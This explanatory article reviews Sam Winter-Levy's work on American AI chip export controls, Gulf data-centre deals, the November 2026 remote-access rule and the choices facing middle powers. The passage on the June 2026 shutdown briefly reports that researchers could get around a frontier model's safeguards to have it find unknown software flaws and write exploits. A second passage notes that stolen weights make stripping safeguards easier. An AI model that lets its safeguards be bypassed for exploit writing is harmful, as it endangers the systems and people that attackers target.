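# Sam Winter-Levy on AI, national power and American AI exports

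## Who is Sam Winter-Levy, and what policies does he write about?

Sam Winter-Levy studies the geopolitics of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he is a senior fellow working on technology and international affairs. Most of his work concerns the computing power behind advanced AI, which American companies dominate and many other governments want. He came to the subject from the study of war. According to his Carnegie profile page, he worked as an editor at Foreign Affairs, reported for The Economist and earned a doctorate at Princeton, where he studied the strategic benefits and drawbacks of proxy warfare, or fighting through someone else's forces. A government that arms a proxy gains influence but gives up some control, and much of the debate over chip exports concerns a similar tradeoff.

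Winter-Levy published his main texts on AI between October 2024 and March 2026. In *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* (Foreign Affairs, October 2024), he asks how Washington should handle Gulf monarchies that want American chips and also do business with China. In *The AI Export Dilemma* (Carnegie, December 2024), he asks how much of its AI technology the United States should share with the rest of the world, and on what terms. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, August 2025), written with Nikita Lalwani, is about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *The AI Divide* (Foreign Affairs, February 10, 2026), written with Anton Leicht, is about what countries can do if they cannot build leading AI themselves. A Mexican university's summary of the essay, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, gives their options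 as siding with the United States or China, playing the two off against each other, or paying for technology of their own. *America's AI Exports Program* is a report on how the Trump administration should run its scheme for selling American AI abroad. The Institute for Progress's author page, *Sam Winter-Levy*, dates it to March 2, 2026.

### Chips, compute and weights

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. Its designers choose the operations and their order. What it can do depends on its weights, the numbers that set how much each operation counts. A new model's weights are useless, so its output is noise. Training means feeding the model huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)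 estimates that training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips and several months or more. The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them.

When a trained model runs, its weights stay fixed, and the chips only carry out its operations on whatever a user has typed. One answer takes little computing power, but a popular service gives so many answers that running models also fills data centers. Specialists call the computing power used to train and run models "compute", and the most capable models at any given time "frontier models".

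A government that wants to control AI can have customs officers count chips, because they are physical goods. A model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy, send anywhere in an instant and use to run the model. Having the weights also makes it easier to strip out the developer's safeguards. The thief still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

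American power over other countries' AI comes mainly from chips. US companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates in Foreign Affairs that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the United States still claims authority over them under the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau can therefore require a license for a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

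### From a ban on China to a rule for the world

The Bureau released its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send China the most advanced chips or the machines that make them. The Bureau gave largely military reasons. It expected the Chinese armed forces to use AI for planning, weapons design and electronic warfare, and the Chinese state to use it for surveillance.

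A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical limits and extended the license requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also required a license for chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company meant to install them. The rule covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese developer could still pay for time on chips that someone else owned in, say, Malaysia.

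The 2023 rule gave Washington bargaining power in the Gulf. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted Nvidia chips, but it also had Chinese investments and Huawei equipment. After months of talks, G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese firms, removed the Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as its partner, and Washington granted licenses for the chips. Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) says that Microsoft and the Biden administration considered the deal an important achievement because it drew a swing state (a country that deals with both Washington and Beijing) away from Chinese suppliers. But the negotiations had taken so long that nobody wanted to repeat them country by country.

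### The AI Diffusion Framework

The administration responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a standing system that covered the whole world. The Bureau released it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. It required a license to export advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers.

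| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No cap, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
| Two | Nearly everyone else, including India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and 19 members of NATO | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or double that if its government gives Washington security assurances |
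| Three | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau | In effect none, as before |

The Bureau set the cap at 790 million points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Carnegie converted that into roughly 50,000 advanced chips, a figure that isn't in the legal text. Its estimate implies about 15,800 points per chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score more than twice as high, so a country buying those would have reached its cap with fewer than half as many. The cap hardly affected small buyers. A single customer in tier two could take up to 26.9 million points a year without a license, which the White House, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), put at about 1,700 chips.

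Companies could escape the country caps by applying for a special status, "validated end user", in return for security commitments. It came in two forms:

- Universal status was open to companies with headquarters in tier one, and was meant for cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. With one approval they could build data centers almost anywhere outside tier three. They could place no more than a quarter of their total computing power outside tier one and no more than 7 percent in any single country there, and American companies had to keep at least half at home.
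- National status was open to companies from tier two, such as G42. Each approved company received its own allowance in each country, which rose from 633 million points in early 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 chips to about 320,000. The Bureau chose these figures to keep such a company's largest cluster about twelve months behind what it thought the most advanced models would require.

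So the caps were much less strict than they looked for any country whose companies would accept American security terms. The incentive to accept those terms was access to 320,000 chips instead of 50,000.

The Framework also placed the first export controls on model weights. They applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Carnegie noted that no existing model met that threshold. The Bureau would normally refuse to license such weights for anyone outside tier one, while companies from tier one could hold them in most of the world under set security conditions. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, were exempt. So was any closed model weaker than the best open one, because there would be no reason to steal it. Foreign customers could still use even the strongest American models over the internet. The Bureau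 wanted to control where the weights and the large clusters were located.

The Framework's name is misleading, because "diffusion" suggests a plan to spread American AI, while most of the provisions restrict exports. The word partly fits, since the drafters wanted approved buyers to get the technology in stages, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". But in Winter-Levy's writing, a strategy of diffusion means nearly the opposite policy, exporting as fast and as widely as possible.

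### Repeal and the Gulf deals

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the Framework, and the Trump administration never enforced it. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials to ignore it. The announcement criticized the rule for imposing burdensome requirements and for having "downgraded" dozens of countries to second-tier status. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement later.

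President Trump was in Riyadh that day. Nvidia announced that Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, would buy 18,000 of its newest chips as a first step. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for G42 to build an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the Gulf sales by citing the need "to win the AI race".

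Half a million chips a year is ten times what the Framework's basic cap would have allowed the UAE through 2027. The fairer comparison is with the special status, which would have allowed G42 alone about 320,000 chips by 2027 if it had qualified. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would total nearly as many over three years, with roughly double the computing power because the chips are newer. However, in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy only the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each.

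Policy toward China loosened over the same period. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some weaker AI chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a decision Winter-Levy discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* followed on January 15, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the Bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge each application separately. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that American buyers had enough supply and that safeguards on remote access were in place.

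### The rule of November 2026

After the half-repeal, the Framework was still on the books but nobody enforced it, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements had survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on May 31, 2026, that chips for Chinese companies anywhere in the world still needed a license, because that requirement was older than the Framework. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

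Two weeks later, on June 12, the Bureau ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates their return to July 1. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the order was the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The Framework had not restricted this kind of access over the internet.

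Chinese firms could still rent computing power abroad until the autumn. In November, attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies them with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports suspicions that the company had also diverted Nvidia chips into China. Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security presented a new rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

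The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance. At the Framework's ratio, that is about 760 chips, less than half of what the Framework would have let one ordinary customer buy in a year without a license. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across linked sites. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or face restrictions on future supplies.

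The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the official reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will end up elsewhere. The rule also removed most of the Framework from the regulations, including the control on weights, eighteen months after the Commerce Department announced the repeal. But the Bureau kept one of the Framework's less noticed changes, which extended its authority over foreign-made chips from a list of destinations to the whole world.

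## How widely should the United States share its AI technology?

American rules on chip exports changed direction several times between 2022 and 2026, partly because the officials and companies behind them wanted different things. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in December 2024, Winter-Levy sorts their aims into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. He endorses none of them. He drew on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers from both American parties, and with officials and analysts in cities such as Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. He admits that the categories are crude. A person can support controls on chips and oppose them on software, and a government can borrow from all three strategies.

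Events in the Gulf had made the question urgent. In *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, Winter-Levy describes a September 2024 summit in Riyadh where American and Chinese companies both pitched their products. Saudi Arabia was planning a $40 billion AI fund, and American AI companies were eager for capital and energy. Some policymakers in Washington hoped that promising computing power to Saudi Arabia and the UAE would draw them away from China and strengthen a coalition against Iran.

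### Control

A strategy of control would keep the most advanced technology within a small group of countries. Winter-Levy expects the group to include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with Washington, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE would be outside it. Washington would require licenses for chips, large computing clusters and the weights of frontier models, and could also restrict Americans from helping to develop the technology in certain countries.

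The strategy appeals most to national security officials and to analysts who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. Winter-Levy thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated it most clearly in a 2024 memo. Aschenbrenner compared AI to the Manhattan Project and asked whether "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" should control AI infrastructure.

The best argument for control is that a government can do things to a data center on its own soil that it can't do from a distance. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, which would have been easier in Saudi Arabia. A host government that thought a major breakthrough was near could also seize the data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

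Supporters of export limits also worry about safety. The United States and China already have reasons to cut corners on testing because each fears the other will get ahead, and a third or fourth competitor would make restraint even harder. Finally, the United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips for now, and security hawks think even a temporary lead is worth protecting.

### Diffusion

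Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell AI abroad as fast as possible. They promote open models and oppose new government powers over exports. Almost all of them reject controls on software, though some accept limited controls on chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Meta and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz supported versions of this view, and American chipmakers were at least skeptical of wider controls on hardware. Winter-Levy calls some of this opposition self-serving, but he also presents a case for diffusion that doesn't depend on anyone's profits.

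Part of the case for sharing is that American companies could lose markets under export controls. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and chip controls could do the same for foreign chipmakers. While it faced limits on American chips, Saudi Arabia expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI startup Zhipu. Early sales matter especially in cloud computing, where switching suppliers is expensive.

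Some supporters add that countries export their values along with their AI. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump had picked for a senior State Department post, contrasted American AI with Chinese AI "built for surveillance, censorship, and intellectual property theft". The claim that AI exports carry values is more plausible for models than for hardware, because a government that buys American chips can run surveillance software on them.

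The most fundamental argument for sharing AI abroad comes from the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many industries can use. Historically, these technologies have shifted the balance of power slowly, because their effects depend on productivity gains across the whole economy. On this view, the countries that gain most are those that use a technology widely, regardless of who had it first. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution, and by this account mainly shrank the market for British manufacturers.

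### Leverage

Under a strategy of leverage, Washington would sell chips and models on conditions it negotiates with each country. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research organization RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted those conditions to cover only AI. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, check who rents its data centers and keep a register of its chips. More traditional foreign policy specialists would ask for much more, such as a break with Huawei, an end to military exercises with China, votes at the United Nations or access to bases.

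Sharing the technology is attractive because the United States gets something in return for an advantage it may soon lose. It is nearly the only seller of advanced chips in large numbers, and that position will weaken as Chinese production grows.

Winter-Levy finds several practical difficulties with bargaining over AI exports. American officials may ask for too little and give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or ask for too much and lose the deal and perhaps the partner. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for the G42 licenses, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing cited the delay as proof of American arrogance. And if each country gets its own number of chips, a system one industry source called a "trustometer", everyone can see how much Washington trusts each country.

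### How soon will AI change the balance of power?

Much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion is about how quickly AI's effects will arrive. Supporters of control often expect abrupt breakthroughs that would put the first country to reach them far ahead, so they value even a short delay to rivals. If AI instead spreads over decades, as electricity did, a short delay achieves little and American companies lose customers.

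The latest evidence on the speed of research favors supporters of control. The evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At double the pace, a twelve-month lead covers as much progress as a twenty-four-month lead did before. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

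The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) suggests a longer wait. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR published.

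METR and the panel could both be right, because METR studied one company's progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, while the panel's milestone covers a whole class of occupations, including those where success is hard to define. Neither addresses how long economies and armies take to make use of a technology once it exists, which is Ding and Dafoe's point. The faster pace therefore strengthens the case for guarding frontier weights and the largest clusters, the source of a lead in research, more than the case for limiting the smaller numbers of chips that ordinary businesses need.

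### Could China supply the chips instead?

The United States can control who gets advanced chips, and use access to them as leverage, only if China can't sell comparable ones. If China could, a buyer refused by the United States could get chips there instead, and American companies would lose the sale. In 2024 Winter-Levy wrote that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many, though he warned that this might change.

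The gap between Chinese and American AI chip production hadn't changed much by 2026. In mid-2025 Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Alasdair Phillips-Robins, in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, cited public reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 AI chips for Huawei that year. The Trump administration estimated Huawei's yearly output at only 200,000 chips, or 1 to 2 percent of American production, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. For 2026, the Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, and the United States about 6.89 million. Counting in B300 equivalents allows for differences in quality.

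China's exports of AI chips are smaller still. In May 2025 Malaysia announced the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, of just 3,000 chips. The preliminary US agreement with the UAE that month was for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Even if Huawei exported every AI chip it made in 2026, leaving none for Chinese companies, it could supply only about a third of that number.

China could compete for customers who only want to run models, such as a ministry that wants a chatbot, long before it could equip a campus in Abu Dhabi. The two Carnegie authors think Beijing may use small clusters of Huawei chips, with Chinese models on them, to tie other countries to its technology.

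American chip sales to China could also ease the Chinese chip shortage. The Atlantic Council warns that access to Nvidia's H200 chips would let Chinese AI companies compete globally until Chinese factories catch up. Winter-Levy wants tighter export controls. In July 2025 he and Phillips-Robins, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in Foreign Policy that the Trump administration's eagerness for a trade deal with Beijing had hampered its ability to impose new controls. Writing alone that December, Phillips-Robins argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) that Trump could still keep the American lead.

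### The system Winter-Levy prefers

Winter-Levy first took a position in January 2025, when the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Framework. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he said much of the reasoning behind the rule was sound, but the rule itself was highly complex and full of compromises and exceptions. He thought it would work only if officials could process licenses quickly and the United States made it easier to build data centers at home.

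Four months later he and Phillips-Robins proposed a revised version of the rule in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They would have moved Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union into the favored tier, given India a larger allowance and told other countries that they could earn promotion. American cloud companies would have had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States, but could have spread the rest more freely. They wanted a stricter limit on small orders than Biden's, with a license-free allowance that started at 300 chips instead of about 1,700 and doubled each year for three years, because a smuggler with several shell companies could have collected the larger allowance many times over.

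They rejected each of the three strategies in its pure form. An American monopoly would cut companies off from the plentiful electricity of Canada, Australia and Norway, and Washington could lose the help of Japan and the Netherlands in keeping chipmaking machines from China. Nearly free exports would allow large-scale smuggling and move a strategic industry to the Gulf. Bargaining with every country separately would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licenses, with four government departments able to object to each one. They expected that to end in lopsided deals or a logjam.

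They also predicted that controls on a few smuggling hotspots would push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America, and force further rounds of controls. The November 2026 rule fits this prediction well, since it added license requirements for Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. It is impossible to know whether tiers would have worked better, because the Trump administration never enforced them.

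### The argument over the Gulf

Winter-Levy stated his views most sharply in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Foreign Policy essay published just before Trump's visit to the Gulf. He and Phillips-Robins argued that American companies were trying to buy every chip they could find, so any chip that went to a Gulf company was one fewer for them. Selling only to American companies in the Gulf wouldn't solve the problem, they argued, because once one of them took advantage of the cheap energy and capital there, its competitors would feel pressure to follow. If the United States couldn't build fast enough at home, they preferred Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway to the Gulf.

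They also doubted that the Gulf governments had really turned away from Beijing. China was the UAE's largest trading partner outside oil and the biggest buyer of Saudi oil, and the Chinese and Emirati air forces had trained together in Xinjiang. The authors found it "revealing" that Beijing didn't protest when G42 cut its ties with Huawei. This is weak evidence, since China may have wanted to avoid quarreling with a useful partner.

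Still, they wanted a deal in which American companies could build some data centers, though not their largest, with local partners, and Emirati companies would get enough chips to train models one generation behind the best. In exchange, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, pass their own export control laws and let American officials check how they used the technology.

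A week later, in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) measured the risk by the number of chips exported, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's older H100. They called tens of thousands over two to three years manageable. More than about 400,000 in two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course to build frontier-scale data centers, and more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world. They also asked who would own the chips, what security rules would apply and what Washington would get in return. Because AI chips need replacing after three to five years, they considered the threat to withhold future licenses the best way to enforce any deal. By their conversion rate, the 35,000 Blackwell chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November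 2025 equal nearly 90,000 H100s, close to the top of the range they called manageable.

Supporters of the deals thought that distrusting the Gulf states would do more harm than trusting them. Mohammed Soliman (2025), of the Middle East Institute, argued in Foreign Policy that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had already shown that they clearly preferred American technology and could bring it to emerging markets in Asia and Africa. If Washington turned them away, it would risk "creating a vacuum that China will be quick to fill." Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes an opportunity for "anchoring Gulf states more firmly into the United States's tech orbit" and for steering their capital toward American AI. An essay in War on the Rocks argues for moving quickly because "the first mover sets the standards and the dependencies."

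The figures on Chinese output weaken Soliman's argument that China would fill the vacuum if the United States held back, at least for large data centers. The Gulf's money and speed are better arguments for exporting there. Before the war with Iran, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with two years in the United States.

In July 2025 Winter-Levy warned in the Washington Post that data centers in the Gulf were vulnerable to drones. *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, by Marks, credits the article to him and Chris Chivvis. In March 2026, during the war, Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Winter-Levy told Fortune (2026) that an attacker doesn't need to hit the servers, because losing some of the cooling units can shut down a whole site. Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July 2026.

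Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, called it "misguided" to treat the strikes as the end of the Gulf's ambitions. In Foreign Policy he also disputed the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the Gulf governments pressed on with their plans, so they evidently agreed with him. Winter-Levy had called the Gulf the wrong place to build, and its governments' determination doesn't show otherwise.

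In June, Winter-Levy offered his own alternative in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which urged democracies to build more AI infrastructure while they had a chance to pull ahead.

On July 14, 2026, the Trump administration moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies, which freed G42 to buy advanced chips without the earlier security conditions. Winter-Levy and his co-authors criticized the decision in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), writing that they saw no new Emirati security commitments or concessions on China. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, and the UAE had supported Washington in the war. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may also have influenced the decision.

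Until then only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, more than a year after Trump's visit. So the UAE first got the logjam and then, if Winter-Levy is right about the terms, the lopsided deal he and Phillips-Robins had predicted.

Permission to buy chips may not be enough to make the Gulf an AI power. An article in Just Security assumed that the war would delay construction by six months, raise construction costs, excluding computer equipment, by 10 percent, and add a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. On those fairly cautious assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

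They also pointed out that the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers had been conditions of the export licenses, so they ended with the licenses. The November rule restored part of that protection, because its license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies also covers the UAE.

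## What should the United States sell to countries that cannot build leading AI?

Few governments can offer American companies as much capital and cheap energy as the Gulf monarchies. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, look at the market from the buyers' side. Their main concern is what they call the AI middle powers, such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which have money and capable governments but can't build frontier models on their own. By their figures in Foreign Affairs, the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers and command 90 percent of its computing power. (Colin Kahl's estimates of the two countries' computing power add up to about 80 percent.)

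In earlier technological revolutions, latecomers could adopt the new technology gradually and catch up. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect this to be harder with AI because the leaders' advantages reinforce each other. More computing power makes better models, which attract more users, whose payments fund more computing power.

### Why importing AI is risky

A country can't stockpile answers from a frontier model the way it can stockpile oil against an embargo, because every query runs on equipment that a few American companies control. The US government can restrict access to that equipment through export controls or sanctions. In February 2026 Winter-Levy and Leicht thought a cutoff would do limited damage because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI, but they expected the danger to grow as more came to rely on it.

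A data center at home gives the host government more control over its data but leaves it dependent on foreign suppliers. The chips come from supply chains that Washington controls, and they need maintenance and replacement. The model also falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. A country can also try to build its own models, as France has with Mistral and Canada with Cohere, but both companies trail the American and Chinese leaders.

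A country that did without AI would still face foreign competitors and criminals who use it. Winter-Levy and Leicht fear that a weaker model may be good enough for a hacker while the defender needs the best one, which would make a close relationship with a leading developer part of national security.

They see three ways for a middle power to keep its access. One is to side with a great power, as the United Kingdom seems to be doing through regulatory cooperation and infrastructure deals with the United States. This should help if Washington starts to reserve its best AI for friends, but it leaves the country badly exposed if relations worsen, because replacing American services could take months or years. Britain has already had some trouble of this kind, when Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with it in December 2025 over food safety standards.

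Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia come closest to hedging, which means courting both American and Chinese investment and using the competition to get better terms. Hedging has few downsides while markets stay open, but a country that hedges could lose access if the world divides into blocs. India is also hedging, according to an article in Just Security, because the United States has moved away from export rules that apply to everyone.

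The most ambitious course is to build frontier AI at home. France says it wants to, but Winter-Levy and Leicht think its plans fall short in energy, computing power and talent. An underfunded attempt could leave a country with expensive models that nobody prefers. Even a successful attempt might not pay if the profits from AI go to companies elsewhere in the supply chain. Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that middle powers may choose different courses, but advise all of them to avoid any that would shut out imported frontier models.

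Access to AI alone gives a country no influence over its supplier. To gain influence, the country needs something the great powers can't easily replace. The best example is ASML, a Dutch company whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Every factory that makes such chips needs these machines and ASML's continuing help with them, and the United States couldn't quickly build its own machines. Training data is a weaker asset because a country can sell it only once. India has large stores of data from its professional services industry, and Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that India could sell this data piecemeal and have nothing left to bargain with.

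They also see an opening for countries that are good at using AI in factories, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States has moved much of its manufacturing abroad and needs allies to match Chinese production. This approach is more promising for most middle powers than looking for another ASML, though it will take industrial policy and a willingness to block some foreign takeovers.

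### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 12, four months after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign access that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models until July 1. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), public reports say an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Users could then have directed the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

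Washington was apparently trying to contain a security risk rather than extract a concession, but the effect on a foreign hospital or bank would have been the same. The order covered British users as well as Chinese ones, so the United Kingdom was not exempt despite siding with Washington.

A foreign government also could not easily predict the next order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. Ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary review of new models before their release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the review is backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

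The shutdown lasted only 19 days, and Americans lost access to the models too, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. Foreign users may not keep that protection, because a future order could cut off foreigners alone if Anthropic learns to verify its users' nationality.

### Is there a fallback?

A government can prepare for a cutoff by downloading an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the best open-weight models, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on December 3. A ministry that lost its American service could switch to a model about as good as the best closed models available in early September, if it had enough chips to run it.

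This is an exception to the claim that AI can't be stockpiled. Winter-Levy and Leicht were right that France and Canada hadn't caught up, but a country can have a spare model without having a national champion. The short gap also supports Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

The fallback is poorer in cybersecurity, where a weaker model may be least adequate for defense. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a gap about twice Raschka's overall figure. A country that wanted to avoid Chinese models would also have to accept a weaker one, since Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. A stockpile also needs newer models over time, but Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights, or fall further behind now that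 the November 2026 rule makes it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad.

A lag of a few months matters more for some uses of AI than for others. In February 2026 Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that adopting AI well matters more than building it. Ding and Dafoe's work on general-purpose technologies supports this view. The argument is convincing for a tax office or a car factory, because reorganizing the work around a model will usually take longer than three months. It is less convincing for defense against hackers, who may need to find only one flaw before the defenders do.

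### What would buyers want from America?

If a slightly weaker model is good enough for many buyers, they can get one from China. Marianne Lu, a researcher at Stanford, and Winter-Levy warned of this in *The Other AI Race* (2025), a Carnegie article on the Global South. In Southeast Asia, they wrote, Chinese cloud providers typically charged 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly supported 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 4 supported twelve. Lu and Winter-Levy allow that Alibaba's figure may be partly marketing, but it still shows which customers the company was trying to reach.

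They wanted Washington to concentrate on a few large markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. American companies would offer data centers together with applications for hospitals, schools and public offices, and American diplomats would talk about local problems more than about China. Washington would also have to accept some Chinese technology in these countries. If it refused to, it might be left with partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay.

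Financing was another weakness. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, authorized $8.4 billion in 2024, compared with $117.5 billion from the World Bank. Its program for competing with China covers ten industries, but between 2020 and 2023 the program gave 88 percent of its support to renewable energy and wireless communications. Lu and Winter-Levy wanted more lending for data centers, on easier terms, and looser rules on how much of each project must come from the United States.

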